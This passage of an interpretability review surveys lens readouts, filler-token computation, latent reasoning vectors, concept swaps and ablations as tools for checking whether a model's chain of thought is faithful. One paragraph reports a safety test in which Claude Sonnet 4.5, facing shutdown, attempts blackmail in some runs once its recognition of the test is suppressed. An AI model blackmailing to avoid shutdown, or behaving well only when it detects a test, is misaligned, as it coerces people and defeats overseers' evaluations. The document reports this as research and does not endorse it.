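However, the J-lens may rank a number low in its readout even when the model is using that number. When the same researchers swapped one concept for another inside the model, the swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't line up with the lens's directions for number tokens.

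The written text can also be unrelated to the calculation. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Experiments with filler tokens replace the sentence with a row of dots.

### Learning to compute over dots

In 2023, researchers found that giving Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 filler in place of a chain of thought didn't help. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a small model (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on a problem called 3SUM. The model sees a list of digit pairs and must decide whether any three of them add up to (0, 0), counting only the last digit of each sum. With A = (0, 1), B = (1, 0), C = (7, 3) and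 D = (2, 7), the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to (10, 10).

A written solution can list the sum of every pair of inputs and check each sum for a third input that completes it. For example, B and C add up to (8, 3), and D completes that sum. No sum depends on any other, so a model can compute them all in parallel. In one layer, each dot attends to two inputs and adds them. In the next layer, each dot checks for a third input that completes its sum, and the answer position then checks whether any dot has a match.

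With dots, the model reached 100 per cent on 3SUM and 94 per cent on a related problem. Without them it failed on both, even though Pfau and colleagues trained the 3SUM models without dots for five times as many steps. But the model learned to use the dots only when the training data also included written solutions whose steps could be worked out in parallel. Solutions in which each step depended on the last, as in most human reasoning, were not enough. This agrees with the theory that dots give a model more room for parallel work but can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps as written text can.

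In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a model of the same size on 3SUM and applied the logit lens at the dots. In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens were mostly numbers. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated the fourth, often with a number ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model computes the hidden steps early and then overwrites them. Making the model output its highest-ranked token other than a dot recovered the hidden steps without loss of accuracy.

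Part of this result has a simpler explanation. Half of the training sequences contained written steps and half contained dots, so a number may rank second only because the model had also learned to write numbers at such positions. The modified procedure also feeds each recovered number back into the model, which turns the row of dots into an ordinary chain of thought.

Some more recent large models benefit from filler without special training. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 46 to 57 per cent, while several other models gained nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points, but the researchers could not stop it from writing out its reasoning. They discarded the outputs where it did, which probably left an easier set of problems. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model works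 on the question at the filler positions, because the gain in the multiplication test described earlier remained when those positions could not attend to the question.

### Reading the filler positions of two large models

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they computed over filler. They used four kinds of question:

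- A fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The hidden step is 35.
- The sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The hidden steps are 74 and 6.
- A letter in a name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The hidden step is "Chandigarh".
- A system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, followed by the question "what is 3da − 79?" The hidden steps are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164.

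The equations used made-up variable names and random numbers, so the model had to calculate the hidden steps instead of recalling them. Each prompt included five solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. Dots, counting numbers or letters of the alphabet filled the space between the question and the answer.

Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations from 31 to 61 per cent. On the sum of two facts, it raised accuracy by only three points. It corrected about 9 per cent of all answers there, so it must also have made some right answers wrong. Filler placed before the question had no effect, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a later model with reinforcement learning for reasoning, when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. Kimi could also produce the filler itself. In the 71 per cent of attempts where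 it followed the format, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29 per cent without filler to 46 per cent with 25 counting tokens.

Attention patterns suggest that the models use the filler to pass information from the question to the answer. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer gives up to 16 per cent of its attention to the question. With filler, that falls to 3 or 4 per cent at the same layer, and 13 to 18 per cent goes to the filler, which in turn attends to the question. When the model adds two facts, the first is easiest to read with the logit lens near the start of the filler, the second comes later, and their sum appears in the last layers just before the answer.

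Finding those values in this way requires knowing them already. Brauer and colleagues therefore also built a procedure that could work for someone who doesn't know the hidden steps:

1. Run the model and save the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the model, where its readouts are more reliable. From each token's probability, subtract the average probability of that token at the same layer and position across all the examples.
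3. Add up the differences over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

In symbols, the total for token $v$ in example $e$ is

$$S_e(v) = \sum_{\ell,\,t}\left(p^{(e)}_{\ell,t}(v) - \bar{p}_{\ell,t}(v)\right),$$

where $p^{(e)}_{\ell,t}(v)$ is the lens probability at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\bar{p}_{\ell,t}(v)$ is its average across examples. The subtraction removes tokens that the logit lens favors whatever the question is. It can also remove useful ones. When the filler consists of counting numbers, for instance, number tokens score high in every example, and subtracting the average can hide a number that is also a hidden step. It also depends on having many similar examples, which an auditor with a single suspicious transcript would lack.

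The judge, a Claude model, sees neither the question nor the answer, though for addition it is told how many numbers to look for. A sample list in the paper begins with the Chinese word for boron and also contains "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. Their atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, which may be why "Californ" is in the list.

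The table gives accuracy before and after filler, and how often the procedure recovered the hidden step in questions the model answered correctly. For the sum of two facts, both numbers had to be among the top two number tokens or the judge's top two guesses. For the equations, the target was the value of the middle variable, 81 in the example.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without and with filler (%) | Step in top two tokens (%) | Step in judge's top two guesses (%) |
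|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54, 72 | 85 | 94 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21, 24 | 35 | 82 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27, 36 | 74 | 90 |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61, 70 | 67 | 93 |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 69, 75 | 62 | 90 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31, 61 | 82 | 83 |

Recovery ranges from 35 to 85 per cent without a judge and from 82 to 94 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of the two judges. When the middle variable of the equations didn't rank first, the top-ranked number was another value from the same problem 95 per cent of the time.

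The choice of lens made little difference when Brauer and colleagues compared a J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 with the logit lens on sums of two facts. Both lenses worked best at the same layer and position for each value, with success rates within two points of each other. The best layers were more than four-fifths of the way through the model, where the two lenses also largely agree on ordinary text. Through the first two-thirds of the model, this J-lens raised all number tokens together. If the lens behaves similarly on Claude, that might explain why 21, 42 and 49 rose together, and their later separation is the better evidence.

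### How much the judge contributes

A judge with some knowledge of chemistry might guess the answer from very little information. To test this, Brauer and colleagues first gave the judge the token list from a different example. Its accuracy fell to around 1 per cent, so it relies on information specific to each example.

Two further controls used the sum of two facts. When the researchers removed everything but numbers from the list, the judge's success rate on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82 to 36 per cent, about the same as the rate from taking the top two numbers. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge's success rate fell to 39 per cent on DeepSeek V3 and from 90 to 28 per cent on Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues infer that the judge selects from candidates already in the list and doesn't generate them.

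In the second control, the correct numbers were no longer in the list, but the judge still named both of them in 39 per cent of cases, presumably by recognizing the elements and recalling their atomic numbers. The element names did come from the model's hidden states, so we still learn what the model was working on, but not whether it had turned "neptunium" into 93. The equations avoid this problem because their random numbers give the judge nothing to recognize. The direct recovery rate there was 82 per cent, and the judge added almost nothing to it.

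### Transplanting the filler between examples

The readouts show that the hidden steps can be decoded. To test whether the models use them, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions and replaced the keys and values at one question's filler positions with those from the other. Keys and values are vectors that a transformer stores at every layer and position, and later positions read them through attention.

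Suppose one question is Mozart's age at death plus 96 (131), and the other is Søren Kierkegaard's age at death plus 96 (138). If the model gets the age from the filler, the filler from the Kierkegaard question should push the answer to the Mozart question toward 138. Across 500 pairs of this kind, with 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens. On 409 pairs of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th.

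The answer switched completely much less often, in 13 per cent of the pairs with a fact and a number and 6 per cent of the pairs of equations. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer 35 per cent of the time, so when it changed the answer, it usually disrupted the calculation without replacing one result with the other. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend to the original question, which conflicts with the transplanted filler.

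A finer version of the test used the sum of two facts, with 50 filler dots. Brauer and colleagues marked the 12 of 53 positions where the first fact was readable with the logit lens in at least 15 per cent of examples. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93 per cent of the shift in rank produced by transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 produced a much smaller shift and never switched the answer. The lens therefore roughly located where the model keeps a value that it later uses. The next section covers swaps of factual intermediates such as "spider", which test the same thing without filler.

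### No filler, filler and written reasoning

The part of the study most relevant to faithfulness compares three ways of solving the same kind of equations. DeepSeek V3 answered 500 questions immediately, 500 after 25 dots, and 500 after writing out its reasoning in a fixed format, which kept each written step at about the same position every time. Brauer and colleagues then plotted where they could read each value with the logit lens.

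Without filler, all the values appear at the answer position, the earlier ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots as filler, they appear in the same order of depth but at many positions. The model seems to do its ordinary single-pass calculation at more positions, which fits the theory that filler can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps. With written reasoning, each value instead appears just before the model writes it.

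This is what one would expect if the written steps report the calculation as it happens. If DeepSeek V3 had first worked out 164 and then written a derivation to match, 164 should have been readable while the model was still writing 102. Part of the pattern would appear even in an unfaithful chain of thought, because the last layers must point to "81" just before the model can write "81". The absence of later values at earlier steps is more informative, but a lens can miss values the model has already computed. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task, and they did not alter any written step or hidden state in it.

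With those reservations, the comparison is modest evidence that written reasoning on problems like these is faithful, in both the values it states and their order. The evidence covers only the format tested, in which the solved examples showed the model what to write and when. The condition with dots shows that the same model can also go through much the same values without writing any of them, in which case a good deal of the reasoning could be read only from the hidden states.

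### What the readouts show when the answer is wrong

Readouts can also help show how a wrong answer came about. On sums of two facts with ten dots, Brauer and colleagues found both facts more often when the model was wrong than when it was right. For DeepSeek V3, the two correct numbers were the top two number tokens in 55 per cent of wrong answers and 34 per cent of right ones. The correct sum was among the top two in only 2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 22 per cent of right ones. These results are connected, because when the sum is in the top two, it leaves room for only one of the facts. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern.

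Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved both facts but failed to combine them. The conclusion about retrieval seems sound. But they searched only for the correct sum, so the model may have added the numbers incorrectly. Searching for the sum the model gave would help to distinguish the two cases.

The models failed differently on capital cities. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong letter, the capital's name was in the top two tokens 48 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when the model gave the right letter. For Kimi K2, the figures were 42 and 57 per cent. In some of the wrong answers, the model probably never retrieved the city. Researchers could therefore use readouts like these to check a model's explanation of an error. If the explanation attributed a wrong sum to a misremembered atomic number, but both correct numbers were readable in the hidden states, researchers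 would have reason to doubt it.

### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut, a training method from 2024, feeds the model's final hidden state back in as its next input in place of a token, which carries information from late layers to early ones without text. CODI, from 2025, trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out a chain of thought, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors and learns to match the teacher's hidden state just before the answer. Because the student learns from worked solutions, researchers can test whether its vectors represent the same steps.

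Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, put this question to a three-layer CODI model with six of these vectors. Their task starts from a number and updates it repeatedly:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

Given 6, 9 and 4, the model should multiply 6 by 9 and add 1 to get 55, then keep the remainder after division by 50. That remainder, 5, is the intermediate step. The model should then multiply 5 by 4 and add 1 to get 21.

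With two updates, the intermediate was readable through the logit lens at all six vector positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To see which positions mattered, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored the original hidden states at one position at a time. The right answer came back when they restored the marker that opens the vector reasoning or either of the first two vectors, but not when they restored any later vector. In another test, they let the answer position attend to only one of these positions. Any of the first four vectors could supply most of what it needed. The last two vectors failed both tests, although the intermediate was readable there too.

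The final input, 4 in the example, could not be decoded from the vectors. The model retrieved it directly from the prompt at the answer position. So even on the shortest problems, the model computed the answer only partly from the vectors.

With three updates, the model formed both intermediates. With four to 31 updates, Liang and Pan could read only the last one or two, using either the logit lens or trained probes. Larger models and more vectors did not bring back the missing steps. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate disappeared from the vectors.

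The difference between 50 and a prime comes from how much information each update loses. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, which loses most of the information about the previous number. In general, multiplying by $x$ merges the possible states in groups of $\gcd(x, m)$, where $m$ is the divisor. Of the 49 multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information. The answer then often depends on little more than the last few inputs, so a model can get it without following the whole sequence. With a prime, no multiplier loses information, and the answer depends on the entire history. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in an artificial task where they could directly control how many updates merged different states.

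The teacher writes down every state in the sequence. If the readouts are right, the teacher's chain of thought would not faithfully describe what the student does on longer problems, even when the two give the same answer and even though the student learned from that chain of thought.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the causal role of these vectors in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters by setting one of six vectors to zero and recording how often the answer changed. The answer changed on 10 to 20 per cent or more of school mathematics problems for several models, and mostly on less than 10 per cent of common-sense questions. Some vectors, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others. Zero is an unusual value for a hidden state, so some of these changes may reflect general disruption.

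The researchers also measured how changing one step affected the model's predictions at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, most of the influence went from each step to the next. In models that reasoned in vectors, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector straight to the last. This suggests that written reasoning is more sequential, though the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Li, Bai and colleagues represent each written step by a final-layer hidden state, which in an ordinary transformer can affect later steps only through the next token, whereas Coconut uses the corresponding state as the next input.

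They also found that two readouts of the same vectors can disagree. On yes-or-no questions where repeated runs gave both answers, they took the smaller of the probabilities for "yes" and "no" at each step, which is high while both remain possible. When they scored the two answers in a fixed answer template, one was already well ahead at the first steps, but when they inserted the vector into a separate prompt and read off the next-token probabilities, both kept substantial probability until the last step. Whether a model appears to have settled on an answer therefore depends on the readout used, and the same caution applies to the two-dimensional PCA plots of such models discussed later.

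### Steps that a readout can miss

These experiments work because each hidden step is a number or a name, which a vocabulary readout can display. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to problems that can be divided into such steps, and to models that aren't trying to hide anything. They expect more difficulty in detecting a goal or an intention to deceive, which a judge might have to infer from related words, and even more in detecting steps that no word expresses. Much everyday reasoning consists of weighing considerations or noticing that an objection fails, and nobody can specify the correct hidden token for such steps in advance.

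Even on suitable problems, a missing step is hard to interpret. In the equations, the value of the middle variable (81 in the example) was among the top five number tokens 95 per cent of the time. The product on the way to it (102) appeared there only 42 per cent of the time, and the starting value (51) only 22 per cent, although the prompt states it. The model must have had access to the starting value to solve the problem, so it may have read that value from the question without copying it into the filler. It may have represented the product in a form the lens can't read, or gone from 51 to 81 without forming 102 as a separate step. These possibilities would all produce the same gap in the readout, but they have different implications for whether a chain of thought containing "2 × 51 = 102" is faithful.

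## Experiments that swap or remove what a projection shows

An intermediate that does appear in a readout can also be hard to interpret. A lens may show "spider" because the model uses the concept to look up the number of legs. Or the model may have learned to go straight from "webs" and "legs" to "8", in which case "spider" appears only because it is associated with webs. To tell which, researchers change the representation of "spider" inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match.

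The transplants between filler tokens in the previous section replaced everything stored at a position. With J-lens directions, researchers can try to replace only a single concept.

### How a coordinate swap works

The J-lens gives every token a direction in the hidden state. To exchange "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

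$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ holds the coefficients of the "spider" and "ant" directions that best fit the hidden state $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two coefficients. The part of $h$ outside the plane of the two directions does not change.

Suppose a state has three coordinates, (2.6, 0.8, 5), and the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant". The state then contains 2 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant", and a third coordinate of 5 that lies outside both directions. Swapping the two amounts leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 2 of "ant", which gives (2.2, 1.6, 5). The method uses the pseudoinverse to find the original amounts because the directions overlap. Plain dot products would give 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1, because they count the shared part under both concepts.

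Gurnee and colleagues make this change at every token position across a band of layers, and the model's own layers process the result. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. The prompt doesn't mention ants, and the researchers didn't give the model an ant's leg count. The later layers apparently retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal the hidden state represented.

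The researchers then ran the test on 50 questions, each with one unspoken intermediate, and chose the replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most likely next token. The swap succeeded on 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Whether a swap only pushes a word into the output

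J-lens directions are defined as the ones that make particular words more likely. A swap might therefore change the answer by directly making a word more likely in the output, without changing any step in the reasoning. In its simplest form, this objection doesn't explain an answer of "6" after swapping in "ant", because making "ant" more likely should produce "ant". But the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6", and that overlap might produce the new answer.

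Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediates ("spider" for "ant") or the answers ("8" for "6") at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If the intermediate swap worked only because it carried a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. But in successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth.

This check also helps test a subtler explanation, which Neel Nanda discusses in one of the commentaries Anthropic published on the work. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and replicated some of the findings on an open model. He considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with a sense that the answer is a capital city, and reach "Paris" without first working out "France". If so,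 swapping France and swapping Paris should be about equally effective at the same depth. Nanda thinks the result for Sonnet 4.5 counts against this explanation, but he found that the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B. Researchers who rely on the depth check therefore need to repeat it for the model and kind of question they are studying.

Testing the same swap on several questions gives stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model's answers changed to China's capital, language and continent. A direction that only pushed one word into the output could not do this, because the right word differs from question to question. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when the researchers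 doubled its strength.

In another example, the model had a history of choosing between A and B, learned that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced either set of words with the other, the model reversed its choice. "Switch" is not one of the possible answers, and whether it means A or B depends on the last choice, so pushing that word toward the output doesn't easily explain the reversal.

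The objection is harder to answer when the model writes at length after the edit. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to company email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognizing the test was one cause of its good behavior. Nanda is more hesitant, because the edit may only have stopped the model from writing those words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. If so, the written reasoning would have been part of the cause, and the experiment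 would be weaker evidence about recognition that the model doesn't put into writing.

### Which part of a representation changes the answer

Swapping along J-lens directions can change an answer, but another direction that encodes the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each intermediate without using the lens. For "China", they averaged hidden states over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Varying the clues and questions makes the probe less likely to contain the answer to any one question.

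They split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. They then ran swaps on 90 two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two concepts | 60 |
| The J-space parts of the two probes | 61 |
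| The remainders | 28 |
| The remainders, with the J-space held fixed | 6 |

It is not very surprising that the first two figures are similar, because the J-space part of a probe for China is a sum of J-lens directions. The comparison with the remainder is more informative, because the remainder makes up most of the probe but has a smaller effect. The effect therefore doesn't depend on how much of the representation the researchers change.

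Still, the 28 per cent success rate from swapping the remainders might mean that the model also does some reasoning that the lens can't show. To test this, the researchers swapped the remainders while holding the intermediate's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. This stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space, and the success rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

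The results were similar when Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of the concepts brought the new item into its top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders. The unspoken steps in these experiments therefore seem to use the same kind of representation that the model uses to name something. This suggests that the model could report such steps, but not that it does so in a chain of thought.

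These results cover intermediates that the researchers could name in advance, mostly with a single token, so they don't establish that the J-space carries most of the reasoning in general.

### Why swaps fail

With the best models, three swaps in ten still failed. A failed swap could mean that the model doesn't use the intermediate, but there are several other explanations.

The original concept may have been only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Failures in the 192 trials were concentrated in such cases, including the number words from the previous section.

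A swap can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 4B was asked for the opposite of "undue" and answered "due". Swapping "undue" for "rural" at that word's position changed the answer to "urban", but only in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens still showed formatting tokens and the swap did nothing. From layer 21 on, the swap had no effect because information from the word had already reached later positions. When the word was "comfortable", the lens didn't rank it in the top five until layer 23, and the swap failed at every layer. A failure at one word and one layer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. Swapping at every position, as Gurnee and colleagues do, should reduce this problem.

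The directions are noisy. Nanda argues that this matters more for interventions than for reading, because removing a noisy direction leaves part of the concept behind, and a stronger edit also adds more error. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested single directions on 36 questions that Qwen3.6-27B answered correctly. Removing the direction for the concept the question was about left 26 answers intact, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all 36 intact. The effect is specific to the concept, but most answers stayed correct, either because the direction captured only part of the concept or because the model had another way to reach the answer.

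Stronger edits can succeed more or less often. Doubling the strength raised the number of successes on Claude, as described above. Wang and Reid found that doubling it on Ouro-2.6B, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times, cut successes from 73 to 14 out of 192.

Wang and Reid also reran the main experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, and their results were fairly close to Anthropic's. The swaps across different functions succeeded on 80 of 192 trials, and the swaps on two-step questions succeeded on 47 of 90. The unedited model answered only 57 of those 90 questions correctly, so some of the failed swaps were probably on questions it couldn't answer anyway.

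A successful swap may also act on something broader than its label. *JLence*, an open-source reproduction on four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, controls for this by applying the swap from France to China to a question about Germany, whose answer should not change. On Qwen2.5-7B, it did not change. On Gemma 2 9B, the swap changed France's capital from Paris to Beijing, but it also changed Germany's capital to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The edit seems to have replaced something like "European country". Testing only the question about France would have suggested that the model used a representation of France in particular.

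Another objection, a mathematical one, is that a swap makes a large change in one context, whereas J-lens directions come from tiny changes averaged over many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* treats the Jacobian as the best linear approximation close to a given state and analyzes the bias that arises over larger distances. Wang and Reid report that in Qwen3.6-27B, the averaged map from the middle layers to the output picked the model's top next token only 2 per cent of the time. The same map still carried "Italy" in a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. They suggest that Jacobians from different prompts mostly cancel out when averaged, except along a few directions that carry concepts.

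In a swap, the averaged map only determines the direction of the edit, and the model's nonlinear layers compute everything after that. A poor approximation would make a swap miss its target or produce nonsense, but it is hard to see how it would produce the number of legs on an ant. The objection therefore casts more doubt on failed swaps than on successful ones.

Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, avoid the average by computing a separate edit for each input. They run the selected hidden state through the model's actual remaining layers while blocking access to the earlier context. They then calculate which change to the state would most efficiently raise a chosen word's odds:

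$$\tilde h = h + \frac{S^{*} - S(h)}{\lVert g \rVert^{2} + \epsilon}\,g,$$

where $S$ is the log-odds of the word, $S^{*}$ is the target, $g$ is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the state, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This is still a linear extrapolation, but one fitted to the input. On average, it moved outputs toward the chosen concept more than edits with the J-lens and other readouts did. However, the method explicitly aims to make the model output the word, and the score rewards shifts toward that word. It is therefore more open to the charge of pushing words into the output, and would need the same checks before anyone used it to show that a model reasons with a concept.

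*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the open model Minerva-7B, concludes that the Jacobian map is more useful for reading hidden states than for changing them. Removing the direction of a false claim from 25 prompts made the response worse in three. This is weak evidence against the larger swap experiments because the sample is small and 18 of the prompts used the same kind of framing.

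### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see how much Sonnet 4.5 depends on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position. They spared the directions for the model's top ten predicted tokens, because deleting a word the model was about to output would lower its score without revealing anything about its reasoning. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

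Ablation harmed some of the fourteen tasks much more than others. Heavy ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammar, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer in a given passage. It brought performance on two-step questions close to zero. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, trivia and deciphering a simple code fell well below that of an unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less than those on the two-step questions, so the ablation doesn't simply break the model.

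The result most relevant to written reasoning comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model's score held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered the same problems directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

This is a reasonable interpretation, and it fits the comparison by Brauer and colleagues in which each value became readable just before the model wrote it. But the ablation's design may explain part of the difference. When the model directly answers the earlier calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate value 21 is not one of its likely next tokens, so the ablation can delete it. When the model writes out its steps, 21 is among its top predictions just before it writes the number, so the ablation leaves it in place. The two conditions therefore don't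 undergo the same removal, and the ablation interferes least with the numbers the written steps need.

Written reasoning also gives the model many more tokens over which to compute, and it breaks the problem into steps that each need little unwritten computation. Replacing the steps with filler under the same ablation would show how much the extra tokens help on their own. To test whether the text carries the values, researchers could change a written number during the ablation and see whether the answer changes to match. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model uses what it writes, although the text could still leave out other influences on the answer.

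Attempts to reproduce the ablation on open models have had mixed results. Wang and Reid removed ten J-space directions at each position in Qwen3.6-27B, and the model kept 64 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 97 per cent when they removed ten directions for random tokens. *JLence* found no such difference in smaller models. On Gemma 2 9B, removing a fixed set of 40 J-space directions lowered scores on multi-step reasoning by 36 per cent, while removing a random set lowered them by 32 per cent and did more damage to simpler abilities. *JLence* also tried the more precise method of selecting directions at each position on the two Qwen2.5 models, but this didn't selectively impair reasoning either, so the effect may need a larger model.

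### Information that is readable but unused

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for cases where a readout shows something the model isn't using. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and followed each with different tasks. During the question, they swapped the direction for the passage's language with that of another language. The results for one Spanish passage were:

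| Task | Original answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

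"Spanish" appeared in the readout in every task. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared about equally often whether or not the task depended on it. The swap changed nearly every answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had almost no effect when the model continued the text or looked for the foreign sentence. The presence of "Spanish" in the readout was therefore not enough to tell whether the model was using it.

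The result shows that this particular representation didn't control the continuation. The model may still have used other information about the language, because the swap covered only the tokens of the question and the model could still attend to the Spanish words of the passage itself.

*JLence* did not reproduce this separation. On Gemma 2 9B, a swap from Spanish to French changed which language the model named, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. The repository's explanation is that smaller models use these directions for everything. A concept that is irrelevant to routine processing in one model may therefore matter in another.

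A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and a swap that mapped counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions, the model answered "46", and the swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model could bring the count into the J-space to answer a question, but it didn't need to do so to wrap lines.

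### Directions that steer but cannot be read

Some directions change a model's behavior without matching any word a lens could display. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions that get a model to perform a task such as naming a country's capital. To make one, Nadaf ran a model on prompts with worked examples of the task and on prompts without them, and subtracted the averages:

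$$\mathrm{FV} = \mathbb{E}[h^{\text{examples}}] - \mathbb{E}[h^{\text{no examples}}], \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{FV}.$$

Adding the vector to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, with strength $\alpha$, should make the model do the task without any examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight phrasings of each task, and measured how often steering worked. Nadaf compared this with how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer in its top ten at the best layer of the unsteered model. A task counted as steerable if the first rate exceeded 10 per cent, and as decodable if the second did.

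In 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked and the lens could read the answer. Nadaf had expected to find cases where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, and there were only three. In one case neither worked, and in the other ten steering worked but the lens couldn't read the answer. The most striking of those ten was naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens never did better than 0.056.

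The vectors also made no sense when projected onto the vocabulary. Even for tasks where steering was more than 90 per cent accurate, the top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf infers that a function vector encodes something like an instruction to carry out a computation, not the answer.

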